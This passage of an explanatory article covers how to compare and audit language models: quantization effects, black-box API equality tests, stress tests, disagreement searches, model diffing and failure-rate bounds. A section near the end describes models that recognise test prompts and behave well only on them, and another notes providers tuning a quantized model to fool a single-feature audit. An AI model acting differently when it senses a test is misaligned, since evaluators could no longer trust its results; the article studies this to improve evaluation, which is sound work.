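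KL divergence is harder to convert into flips because it grows with the square of a small change, so flips grow roughly with its square root. A reported reduction in KL divergence therefore comes with a proportionally smaller reduction in flips. For example, quantization-aware training, which prepares a model for compression during training, cut the KL divergence of 4-bit Gemma copies to between 29% and 57% of its usual value, but cut flips only to between 55% and 77%, close to the square roots of the first two figures.

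The conversion from KL divergence also depends on the text. Suppose one text has a divergence of 0.01 at each of its 100 tokens, and another has 0.25 at four tokens and zero at the other 96. Both average 0.01, but the square roots average 0.1 in the first text and 0.02 in the second, so we should expect about five times as many flips in the first. Solutions to arithmetic problems are like the second text, because most of their tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence. In ordinary prose, the divergence is spread more evenly.

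This makes it risky to compare KL figures from different reports. Felicio took all pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and counted how often each measure gave the smaller value to the copy with more flips:

| Copies compared | Wrong order by KL divergence | Wrong order by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
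| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

KL divergence reliably ranks copies of one model on one text, but across reports it misorders about one pair in nine. Anyone who can run both models should count the flips instead, as Felicio recommends, since this takes no more work than calculating a divergence.

Speculative decoding depends directly on this kind of agreement. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and a larger one accepts those it would have chosen itself. The more often the two agree, the more time this can save. In tests with real serving software, Felicio predicted the acceptance rate from total variation with an average error of 1.1% to 2.4%. Predictions from KL divergence were off by 2.5% to 5.1% on arithmetic and by about 18% to 22% on programming.

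### The predictions that failed

The ratio of flips to total variation doesn't mathematically have to be close to 1. A flip at one token requires a total variation of at least half the gap between the original's top two probabilities. In the three-answer example the gap is 0.2, so a flip needs at least 0.1. An alteration that affected only tokens with tiny gaps could therefore cause many flips with very little total variation, while one that affected only confident choices could change the probabilities without causing any flips. Felicio attributes the measured ratios to compression acting much like random noise on the scores from which a model calculates its probabilities. Simulating such noise reproduced those ratios with an average error of 4.2%.

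To find out whether the patterns would hold elsewhere, Felicio wrote down five predictions before generating any data on a new kind of text, computer code. The test used eight of the original 19 models:

| Prediction | Models that passed |
|---|---|
| Flips grow roughly with the square root of KL divergence | 8 of 8 |
| The ratio of flips to total variation stays in its earlier range | 8 of 8 |
| The ratio of total variation to the square root of KL divergence, taken token by token, stays in its earlier range | 4 of 8 |
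| The conversion from KL divergence to flips is predictable to within 15% | 3 of 8 |
| Every compression method stays within 5.5% of one curve relating KL divergence to flips | 0 of 8 |

The prediction about flips and total variation was easy to pass, since any ratio from 0.76 to 1.29 would have passed. The actual ratios, from 0.98 to 1.05, are better evidence than the pass itself. But the prediction that failed for every model was stricter than the study's own claim, and most of the original data would have failed it too.

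A second, harder test of total variation used three models that were new to the study and included compressed models running on real software, whereas the main study had simulated the compression. The ratio stayed within the expected band for 37 of the 38 copies that ran on real software or came from public releases. But on code it fell to 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and just missed its lower limit for Granite, so the prediction failed for two models. Felicio also used total variation to predict flips on one kind of text from results on another. The error for Mistral-Nemo was 15.6%, above the 10% limit, while the same predictions made with KL divergence were off by 34% to 53%. One popular 8-bit format crashed in 10 of 12 runs and remains untested. Total variation is a better guide than KL divergence to how many decisions have changed, but on unfamiliar text the estimate can be off by 10% or more.

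### Testing a model through its text alone

Most customers can't read a model's probabilities, because they use it through an application programming interface (API), a service that takes in prompts and returns text. Several companies may offer the same open model this way, and a company can save money by quantizing it without telling anyone. A company can also change a model's output by mistake. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that a bug, which went unnoticed for weeks, had kept some of the most probable tokens from being chosen, so its models sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts.

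Gao and colleagues developed a test called model equality testing for customers in this position. It works as follows:

1. The customer chooses a set of prompts, preferably from their own work. Gao and colleagues mostly used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles, each of which the model had to continue for up to 50 tokens.
2. The customer collects about 10 continuations per prompt from the API, and the same number from a trusted copy of the model with the same settings.
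3. A program calculates the Hamming MMD between the two sets, comparing only continuations of the same prompt.
4. To see how large this number gets by chance, the program draws both sets from the trusted copy and repeats the calculation, for example 1,000 times. If extra samples are too expensive, it can shuffle the existing ones between the two sets instead.
5. If the API's MMD is larger than 95% of these chance results, the customer concludes that the API and the trusted copy have different output distributions.

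The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference. With 250 continuations from each side, the median power against quantized and watermarked models was 77.4%. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text. The test would typically miss such changes about a quarter of the time, so a pass does not prove that two models are identical. Power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, which many users would consider harmless.

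The test also had more than a 50% chance of detecting that somebody had fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 examples, even after one pass through them. This held when the examples were code and the test used Wikipedia text. Like the experiments on emergent misalignment, this result shows that training on one subject can change a model's outputs on another, although here the change need not be harmful.

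In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints, each one company's version of one model. The endpoints came from nine companies and covered four Llama models. An endpoint passed if it matched the published model at either full or 16-bit precision. Eleven failed, including all four from Perplexity and three from Amazon, while every endpoint from Azure and Together AI passed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang, a co-author, is a co-founder of Together AI. The paper discloses this and says that the company did not see the results before publication.

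MMD also measures how large a difference is. The distance between Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B and the published model was 0.03, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the published model. Perplexity's outputs seemed less varied than they should have been. When the prompt was a fragment about a book of interviews, all three Perplexity continuations that Gao and colleagues print gave the same publisher and year, while the published model's continuations varied.

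Comparing accuracy would have been a rough substitute for the test. On programming problems, differences in accuracy accounted for about 39% of the variation in MMD between pairs of endpoints and reference models. In some pairs, both models had accuracy below 10% but the MMD was high because they failed in different ways. For example, one wrote incorrect programs and the other wrote nonsense.

### Later tests

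*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) adds the requirement that the test still work when a provider tries to evade it. For each prompt, the method ranks one answer from the API among many answers from the trusted copy, using that copy's probabilities. If the two models are the same, the API's answer is equally likely to have any rank, so over many prompts the ranks should be evenly spread. An uneven spread is evidence of a different model.

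*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses much more of the available information. Serving software commonly picks a token by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest total. If the customer knows the provider's random seed, they can generate the same random numbers and work out which token the correct model should have picked. With the right model, more than 98% of tokens match. The method scores each token that doesn't match by how far its total falls below the highest total. It can identify 4-bit quantization almost perfectly from 300 tokens, while subtler changes require a few thousand.

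Karvonen and colleagues also show how easily a quantized model can pass a test based on a single feature. They adjusted one until its average token log-probability, a common statistic, matched the correct model's. A detector that relied on this average then did little better than guessing, but the token-by-token method still worked. To use that method on ordinary requests, though, a customer needs a copy of the model and a provider that shares its seeds and sampling procedure.

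All of these tests can give wrong results when a provider adds instructions to each prompt without telling the customer. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested five models, changing only these hidden instructions. Gao and colleagues' test reported a different model in 10 of 15 comparisons, and the rank-based test did so in 8. A hidden instruction consisting of a single blank space changed the result of Gao and colleagues' test for three of the five models.

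Wang and colleagues call these results false positives, which they are for a customer who wants to know which model is behind an API. But the text did change, and a customer who cares about the text may want to know that, so the two customers need different comparisons.

For the first customer, Wang and colleagues compare which tool a model chooses when several would do the job equally well, such as three programs for adding an event to a calendar. Their test runs 20 such situations 50 times each and measures the MMD between the two sets of choices. It told apart all 630 pairs among 36 models and gave one false alarm in the 15 comparisons with hidden instructions. It found a difference in two of nine commercial endpoints, while Gao and colleagues' test found differences in eight. Nobody outside the companies knows what those endpoints were running, so we can't tell which test was right more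 often.

The test gains reliability by going back to a narrower set of features. Because there are only a handful of tools, MMD can compare the whole distribution of choices, but the test ignores everything else a model does. If a provider changed how a model writes without affecting its choice of tools, the endpoint would still pass. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) narrows the comparison even further, to answers of one token. When asked to choose at random, each model favours different numbers and has a different bias in imaginary coin flips, so the distribution of these answers can help identify a model at very little cost.

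### Different does not mean worse

All the distances described here require a reference to compare against. For an open model, the customer can run the published parameters. For a closed model, the customer can use the developer's own API as the reference to check a reseller, but not to check the developer. To check the developer, the customer can only save some outputs and compare them with later outputs from the same API, which would reveal a change but not whether the first version was the one advertised.

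Distance from the original also doesn't measure quality. Felicio compared two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B that were equally far from the original on arithmetic problems, with nearly the same flip rate. One lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8. Accuracy alone would not have shown that the better copy had changed about as many decisions as the worse one. As with the model upgrades that Xu and Wu studied, someone who relies on particular answers can be worse off with a copy that scores higher.

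Many differences don't matter. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on how many requests they are handling at once. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a model set to always pick the most probable token gave 80 different replies to the same prompt over 1,000 runs. They also found that the outputs of two legitimate programs for running another model differed about as much as they would expect from a mild form of quantization. They excluded one of the programs from their main baseline, and say that users have to decide how much variation to accept. A large enough sample will reveal almost any difference, so a customer should look at how large the difference is, not only at whether the test detected one.

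Finally, even a universal kernel compares the models only on the chosen prompts. An MMD of zero over 25 Wikipedia fragments means that two models continue those fragments in the same way, but it doesn't limit how much they differ on other inputs. In their audit, Gao and colleagues also tested the smaller Llama models on programming problems and general instructions, and three endpoints that had passed on Wikipedia text failed on at least one of these.

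## How are untested behaviours probed, and what can a test establish?

Two models can match on every input in a comparison and still differ on other inputs, so an evaluator looking for untested behaviour has to decide which inputs to try. One approach is to state what the model must do and then build a stress test that can prove the statement false. D'Amour and colleagues call such a statement a contract. An evaluator who doesn't know what to look for can instead search for inputs on which two models disagree.

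### Three kinds of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test. The table illustrates each with an invented item for a model that a clinic might use to decide which patients' messages are urgent.

| Stress test | What the evaluator compares | Example item |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified | Results for different groups within an ordinary test set | "My chest feels tight", from a patient over 75, with that age group scored separately |
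| Shifted | Results on ordinary inputs and on inputs that differ in a specific way | "my chst feels tihgt", from a set of messages with typing errors |
| Contrastive | Answers to matched inputs that differ in one respect | "I'm a man of 50 and my chest feels tight", and the same message with "woman" |

If the model misses more urgent messages from older patients, the stratified test shows that it serves them worse, but not why. Older patients may describe their symptoms differently. In the contrastive test only one word changes, so if the model consistently gives the two messages different answers, that word is the cause. But the clinic has to decide beforehand which changes should matter. A model that gives the same answer for "tight since breakfast" and "tight for ten years" may be ignoring an important difference.

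A shifted test can show how far accuracy falls under new conditions. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to write five reworded versions of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, then tested 34 models on them. Accuracy fell significantly, but the models' ranking stayed fairly stable. Rankings are more likely to stay stable when the models' scores are far apart, and here average accuracy on the original questions ranged from 24%, no better than guessing, to 87%. The result is therefore weak evidence about how rewording would affect the ranking of two models with nearly equal scores.

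### Why one kind of change is not enough

Evaluators often check whether a model uses a piece of information by changing that information and seeing whether the answer changes. Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026) prove in *One Perturbation Is Not Enough* that a single kind of change can't establish which of several inputs a model uses.

Their example is a video of a droplet falling past a ruler. To work out the droplet's speed, a model needs the distance it moves in pixels per frame (m), the number of millimetres per pixel according to the ruler (c), and the frame rate stated in the prompt (f). The correct speed is m × c × f. Suppose that the model's answers follow the more general formula

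reported speed = k × m^θ₁ × c^θ₂ × f^θ₃

Each exponent θ records how strongly the answer depends on one input. All three are 1 for a correct model, and an exponent is 0 if the model ignores that input. If the evaluator multiplies the inputs by a₁, a₂ and a₃, the answer changes by a ratio r, where

log r = θ₁ log a₁ + θ₂ log a₂ + θ₃ log a₃

One kind of change gives one equation in three unknowns, so many combinations of exponents fit. The evaluator needs three independent changes to find all three exponents. Doubling the ruler's scale and then quadrupling it counts as only one change, because the second equation is a multiple of the first. The table shows the ratios that four hypothetical models would produce.

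| Model | Ruler's scale doubled | Whole picture enlarged to twice the size | Stated frame rate doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures correctly | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Ignores the ruler | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ignores the frame rate | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Always gives the same answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If an evaluator only changes the ruler, a model that ignores the ruler will give the same answer as before, but so will a model that ignores everything. Enlarging the picture is not enough on its own to distinguish a correct model from one that always gives the same answer, because neither will change its answer.

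The proof requires the ratio to stay the same for any starting values of the inputs, which is true only of formulas like the one above. Real models may not meet this condition. Khanbayov and colleagues tested three vision-language models, which accept images or video as well as text, on 27 droplet clips. They changed the ruler and the picture size for all three models, but changed the frame rate only for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

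Halving the ruler's scale multiplied Qwen2.5-VL's reported speeds by 0.79 on average instead of 0.5, and doubling it multiplied them by 0.81 instead of 2. The first ratio implies that θ₂ is about 0.33 and the second that it is about −0.31, so the model doesn't meet the condition. It reported 1.5 metres per second for 214 of 243 items, so it behaved much like a model that always gives the same answer, but the proof can't confirm that it was one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results were too noisy to classify, and Qwen3-VL-30B's were mixed.

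The researchers also asked the models to read the ruler's scale. Two of them never got it right, and Gemini was right once in 240 attempts. The ruler had three equally common labels, so a model that ignored it and always gave one of those labels would be right a third of the time. When the researchers told the models to ignore the video and give such an answer, all three scored exactly 33%. Without that baseline, an evaluator might take a score of 30% as evidence that a model can sometimes read the ruler. The clips all came from one recording session, so the experiment illustrates the problem better than it measures how well these models use video.

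### Searching for disagreement

Two good models give the same answer to most ordinary inputs, and those inputs don't help an evaluator choose between them. Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, introduced a way to construct more informative ones. They were comparing mathematical models of human vision, such as models that rate the quality of an image. Their method has three steps:

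1. A computer creates a pair of images that one model rates as differently as possible while the other model's rating stays fixed.
2. It creates a second pair with the models' roles reversed.
3. People look at both pairs and judge how easily they can tell the two images apart.

If people easily see a difference that the first model detects and the second misses, that is evidence for the first model. Wang and Simoncelli therefore prefer the model whose own extreme pairs people can tell apart more easily.

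Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, extended the idea to models that classify images. For a 7 and a 3, they give each image the score

min{P_A(7), 1 − P_A(3), P_B(3), 1 − P_B(7)}

where P_A(7) is the probability that model A gives to the image containing a 7. If A gives 0.9 to a 7 and 0.1 to a 3, and B gives 0.8 to a 3 and 0.1 to a 7, the score is 0.8. A computer starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to raise the score. If it succeeds, at least one of the models must be wrong, and the researchers don't need to know the right answer in advance.

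They used this method to compare nine models of handwritten-digit recognition. Thirty people rated 720 of the controversial images and 100 ordinary digits. Many of the images that two standard classifiers labelled differently didn't look like any digit to people, which counts against both classifiers. The model closest to human judgement learns what images of each digit look like and chooses the digit that best accounts for the picture. None of the nine models fully explained the human ratings.

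An evaluator can also search existing inputs instead of creating new ones. *I Am Going MAD* (2020) describes running several classifiers on a large collection of unlabelled photographs and selecting those on which one classifier strongly disagrees with the others. Running the classifiers takes little effort, and people have to label only the selected photographs. *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (2024) adapts the approach to language models, where human judgement is especially expensive.

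In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied the maximum discrepancy method to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They had ten reward models score five generated answers to each of 1,000 prompts. For every pair of reward models, they selected the ten cases where the two differed most about which answer was better and by how much. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the better answer in each of the 450 cases.

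The ranking differed substantially from the one on RewardBench2, a fixed benchmark. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came last, agreeing with Claude in only 24.9% of its cases, although it ranked much higher on RewardBench2. Claude's judgement may be wrong, so the new ranking is not necessarily better.

### Why a search can't show how common a difference is

The 24.9% figure does not estimate how often the reward model is wrong in ordinary use. The ten reward models' agreement rates average 49.9%, as we would expect when the judge has to side with one of two models that prefer different answers. If all ten models became much more accurate but Luo and colleagues could still find ten disagreements for each pair, the average would stay near 50%.

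Suppose that two language models give importantly different answers to 1,000 of the 100,000 prompts in a collection. An evaluator who reads the answers to 100 random prompts should expect to find one such difference. A program that ranks the prompts well by disagreement could fill a list of 100 with prompts that produce one. But a perfect search would also fill the list if the collection had only 100 such prompts. To estimate how common the differences are, the evaluator needs a random sample of inputs or a reliable count across the whole collection. Controversial images made from noise are an extreme case, because nobody may ever submit one.

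A disagreement search also misses errors that the models share. Golan and colleagues note that an image can fool two models in the same way and so produce no disagreement. Stronger language models tend to share more of their mistakes, so this limitation matters more as models improve.

### Finding the kinds of text where two models differ

A list of disagreements still leaves someone to work out what they have in common. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, automated much of this work. Their method finds groups of words in similar contexts where one model predicts the actual text better than another. It works in four steps:

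1. A program describes each word in a large collection of text by 770 numbers. The first 768 represent its meaning in context, and the last two are the probabilities that the two language models gave it.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that represents each input with only a few active features, learns 3,000 features from these descriptions. Tjuatja and Neubig give the probabilities extra weight so that the network doesn't ignore them.
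3. The program examines up to 50 words that activate each feature most strongly. It keeps the feature if the models' probabilities for those words typically differ by more than 0.1, or by a factor of more than 2.7.
4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet describes what the words have in common, then checks its description against the examples. The researchers correct or discard poor descriptions.

They applied this to versions of two open model families, Llama 2 and OLMo 2, on about 80 million words. Models of the same size from the two families had almost equal perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text. With 13 billion parameters, for instance, Llama scored 8.77 and OLMo 8.76. Yet comparing these same-size models produced more distinct features than comparing models of different sizes or a base model with its chat version. The Llama models were better at predicting quotation marks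 and runs of tabs, and the OLMo models were better at commas, semicolons and some web code.

A worse average can also hide strengths. The chat version of Llama 7B had a higher perplexity than the base model (13.9 against 9.9), but it did better in 17 of the 26 groups the method found. Many of these involved storytelling or common phrases.

Predicting existing text is different from writing new text, so Tjuatja and Neubig checked whether the differences also appeared in text the models wrote. They generated 500 texts with each of the 13-billion-parameter models and tested eight predictions, such as that Llama would use more tabs. Six of the predicted differences were statistically significant. This supports the method, though they chose the eight strings themselves, and most of the differences are minor formatting differences. They judged the method's output mainly by inspecting it, so nobody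 knows how many real differences it missed.

### Generating conflicts between values

In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for more consequential differences. Companies write model specifications to set out the principles a model should follow, but these principles can conflict. The researchers started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They generated over 300,000 requests that each set two values against each other, and gave the requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

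One request was about whether an internet company should charge poor rural customers less than wealthy urban ones. Claude Opus 4's response strongly favoured lower prices on grounds of fairness, while GPT-4.1's stressed profitability. An AI judge scored each response on each value, from 0 (strongly opposes it) to 6 (strongly favours it). Disagreement was the standard deviation of the twelve models' scores. It would be 0 if all the scores matched and 3 if half were 0 and half were 6.

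In over 220,000 of the requests, at least two models differed meaningfully. In over 70,000, the models diverged much more, with some favouring a value and others opposing it. Claude models refused requests up to seven times as often as other models, but usually explained why and offered an alternative. OpenAI's o3 had the highest rate of refusals without explanation.

High disagreement also pointed to problems in the specification. The researchers checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. Requests where all five broke it were 5 to 13 times more common among the high-disagreement requests. Some involved principles that conflict directly, such as assuming that users mean well and refusing to provide dangerous information, while others involved vague wording in the specification. The three AI models that judged compliance agreed only moderately, with a chance-corrected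 agreement of 0.42.

The 70,000 strong disagreements are nearly a quarter of the total, but the researchers designed every request to be difficult, so this proportion can't be applied to ordinary requests. The values came from Claude's conversations and the judges were mainly Claude models, so the comparison may emphasise things that Claude models respond to. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that differences in training data could also explain some of the disagreement.

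### Comparing a new model with its predecessor

Researchers can use similar tools to look for unexpected changes when a developer updates a model. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a newer preview. They gave both versions 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. A language model listed the differences between each pair of responses, and a program grouped similar differences and summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "the preview uses more tables". The researchers then tested the hypotheses on 500 other prompts.

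The preview used tables in 13.9% of its responses, compared with 0.7% for the stable version, and mathematical notation in 11.1%, compared with 5.2%. Google had not documented these changes. They would matter to a business whose software displays the responses as plain text.

Kempf and colleagues also tried models with a known change. One had been trained on risky financial advice, and they easily found that it gave harmful advice, though this behaviour appeared in only 3.4% of the held-out comparisons. Another had been trained to assume that its user was a woman, and they missed that assumption. Both methods they tried instead detected shorter and poorer responses, which were real side effects of the training. The assumption never showed in the responses to the WildChat prompts, so no method that uses only those responses could have found it. They suggest that access to the model's internal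 workings might have revealed it. In *A “diff” tool for AI* (March 2026), Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who study such workings, announced a tool for comparing new models.

A tool that proposes many hypotheses will sometimes propose false ones. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, control this more strictly. They group prompts by topic and show a language model about 20 pairs of responses from each group, and it proposes one difference between the two models being compared. A second language model then scores how well new responses fit that description, without being shown which model wrote them. A hypothesis passes only if the scores separate the two models by more than chance would explain. The threshold accounts for the number of hypotheses tested, so that on average no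 more than 5% of those that pass should be false.

The researchers first changed a model's behaviour by telling it to adopt one of 36 personas. In every run, the method produced at least one correct description of the persona from prompts about other subjects. They then compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. On a large set of prompts about personality and opinions, an average of 108 of 135 hypotheses passed, compared with 41 after a much narrower change that edited the model's knowledge.

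A hypothesis that passes may still describe a small difference. Pope and colleagues measure the size of the difference as the chance that a random response from one model fits the description better than a random response from the other, so 50% means no difference. After the knowledge edit, the average was 63% within the original topic and 57% on other topics. Differences this small show up on average across many responses, but someone reading a single response could hardly tell which model wrote it.

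### What a test with no failures proves

A developer may also want to know that a model never does something, such as revealing a customer's address. If its true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 1,000 trials, this chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

A failure rate above 0.3% would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 0.3% is the 95% upper bound on the rate. When n trials produce no failures, this bound is approximately 3/n.

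| Trials with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 10 million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | about 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 3,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | about 10 |

The true rate could be far below the bound, or even zero. But 1,000 tests without a failure are compatible with up to 30,000 failures in 10 million uses, which may be unacceptable if each failure reveals a private address.

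The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that the grader catches every failure. If a developer runs each of 100 prompts ten times, and the model nearly always responds to the same prompt in the same way, there are only about 100 independent trials and the bound is close to 3%. If the grader misses half of the failures at random, the bound doubles.

Most importantly, the bound applies only if the inputs in actual use resemble those in the test. Suppose that 1% of real conversations are in a language the developer didn't test, and that the model fails in all of them. It will fail 100,000 times in 10 million uses, more than three times the bound, however many tests it passed in other languages. Similarly, a stress test made of unusually difficult prompts can reveal a failure that a random sample would miss, but its failure rate does not estimate the rate in ordinary use.

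### When models recognise a test

Test prompts can differ from real ones in ways the developer didn't intend. They may be tidier, more dramatic or more obviously about safety. If a model has learned to behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, its test results apply only to prompts that look like tests. Training can link a style of prompt to a style of response, so a model can behave this way without any plan to deceive.

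Suppose that a model recognises 90% of test prompts and always behaves well on them, but fails on 1% of the prompts it doesn't recognise. Its failure rate in the test is 0.1%, so it has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 trials without a failure. If that happens, the developer would calculate an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. In ordinary use, where nothing looks like a test, the failure rate is 1%. More trials of the same kind would only make the estimate of 0.1% more precise.

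Developers can reduce this problem by testing on inputs as close as possible to real ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), OpenAI describes taking conversations that people had with an earlier model, removing identifying details, and having the new model write the next response. OpenAI can then estimate how often the new model would misbehave in the same situations.

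OpenAI checked these estimates against GPT-5.4's behaviour after release. For kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a baseline built from challenging prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* also reports that, on measures of whether a model can recognise a test, the replayed conversations looked much more like real use than ordinary tests did.

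Replaying old conversations doesn't work as well when a model uses tools, because the right next step depends on files and other conditions that the developer would have to recreate. Old conversations may also leave out new uses that a more capable model attracts. OpenAI points out that outside evaluators usually can't access private conversations. WildChat is a public alternative, but its users may want different things from a particular product's users.

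### Choosing between two models with equal scores

Suppose an online shop wants a model to answer customers' emails, and models P and Q both score 70% on a relevant benchmark. The shop could choose between them as follows. The numbers are invented.

1. List the required behaviours before looking at any results. The shop decides that replies must state the refund policy correctly, never reveal another customer's details, and follow a format that its software can read. It also decides how many failures of each kind it can accept.

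2. Sample real inputs. The shop draws 500 emails at random from the past year, removes personal details, and sets aside another 1,000 for the final check. It tests both models with the instructions and software that it plans to use.

3. Repeat the queries. Each model answers each of the 500 emails five times. If P passes all five times on an email and Q fails all five, the difference is probably real. Even if both models had a 50% chance of passing every time, only about one email in 500 would show such a split in either direction.

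4. Search for disagreements. The shop runs both models on 20,000 other old emails, and a program selects the 100 pairs of replies that differ most. Staff also write matched emails, such as a polite and an angry version of the same complaint.

5. Judge which differences matter. Staff read the selected replies without knowing which model wrote them. They notice that Q writes longer replies, which the shop doesn't mind, and that P sometimes promises refunds that the policy doesn't allow, especially to angry customers.

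6. Confirm the important differences on fresh inputs. Each model answers the 1,000 reserved emails once, because new emails improve an estimate of the overall rate more than repeated answers do. P promises an improper refund in 24 replies and Q in 6.

The difference in step 6 is 1.8 percentage points. If we treat the two sets of results as independent, its standard error is

√(0.024 × 0.976 / 1000 + 0.006 × 0.994 / 1000) ≈ 0.0054

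or about 0.54 points, so the 95% range runs from about 0.7 to 2.9 points. At 50,000 emails a year, the shop should expect about 1,200 improper promises from P and 300 from Q, provided that future emails resemble the old ones. On this evidence it should choose Q, unless P does worse on nothing else and the shop can block improper promises cheaply.

Neither model revealed another customer's details in the 1,000 replies. That result is still compatible with up to 150 such disclosures a year, so the shop may want to restrict which customer records the model can read.
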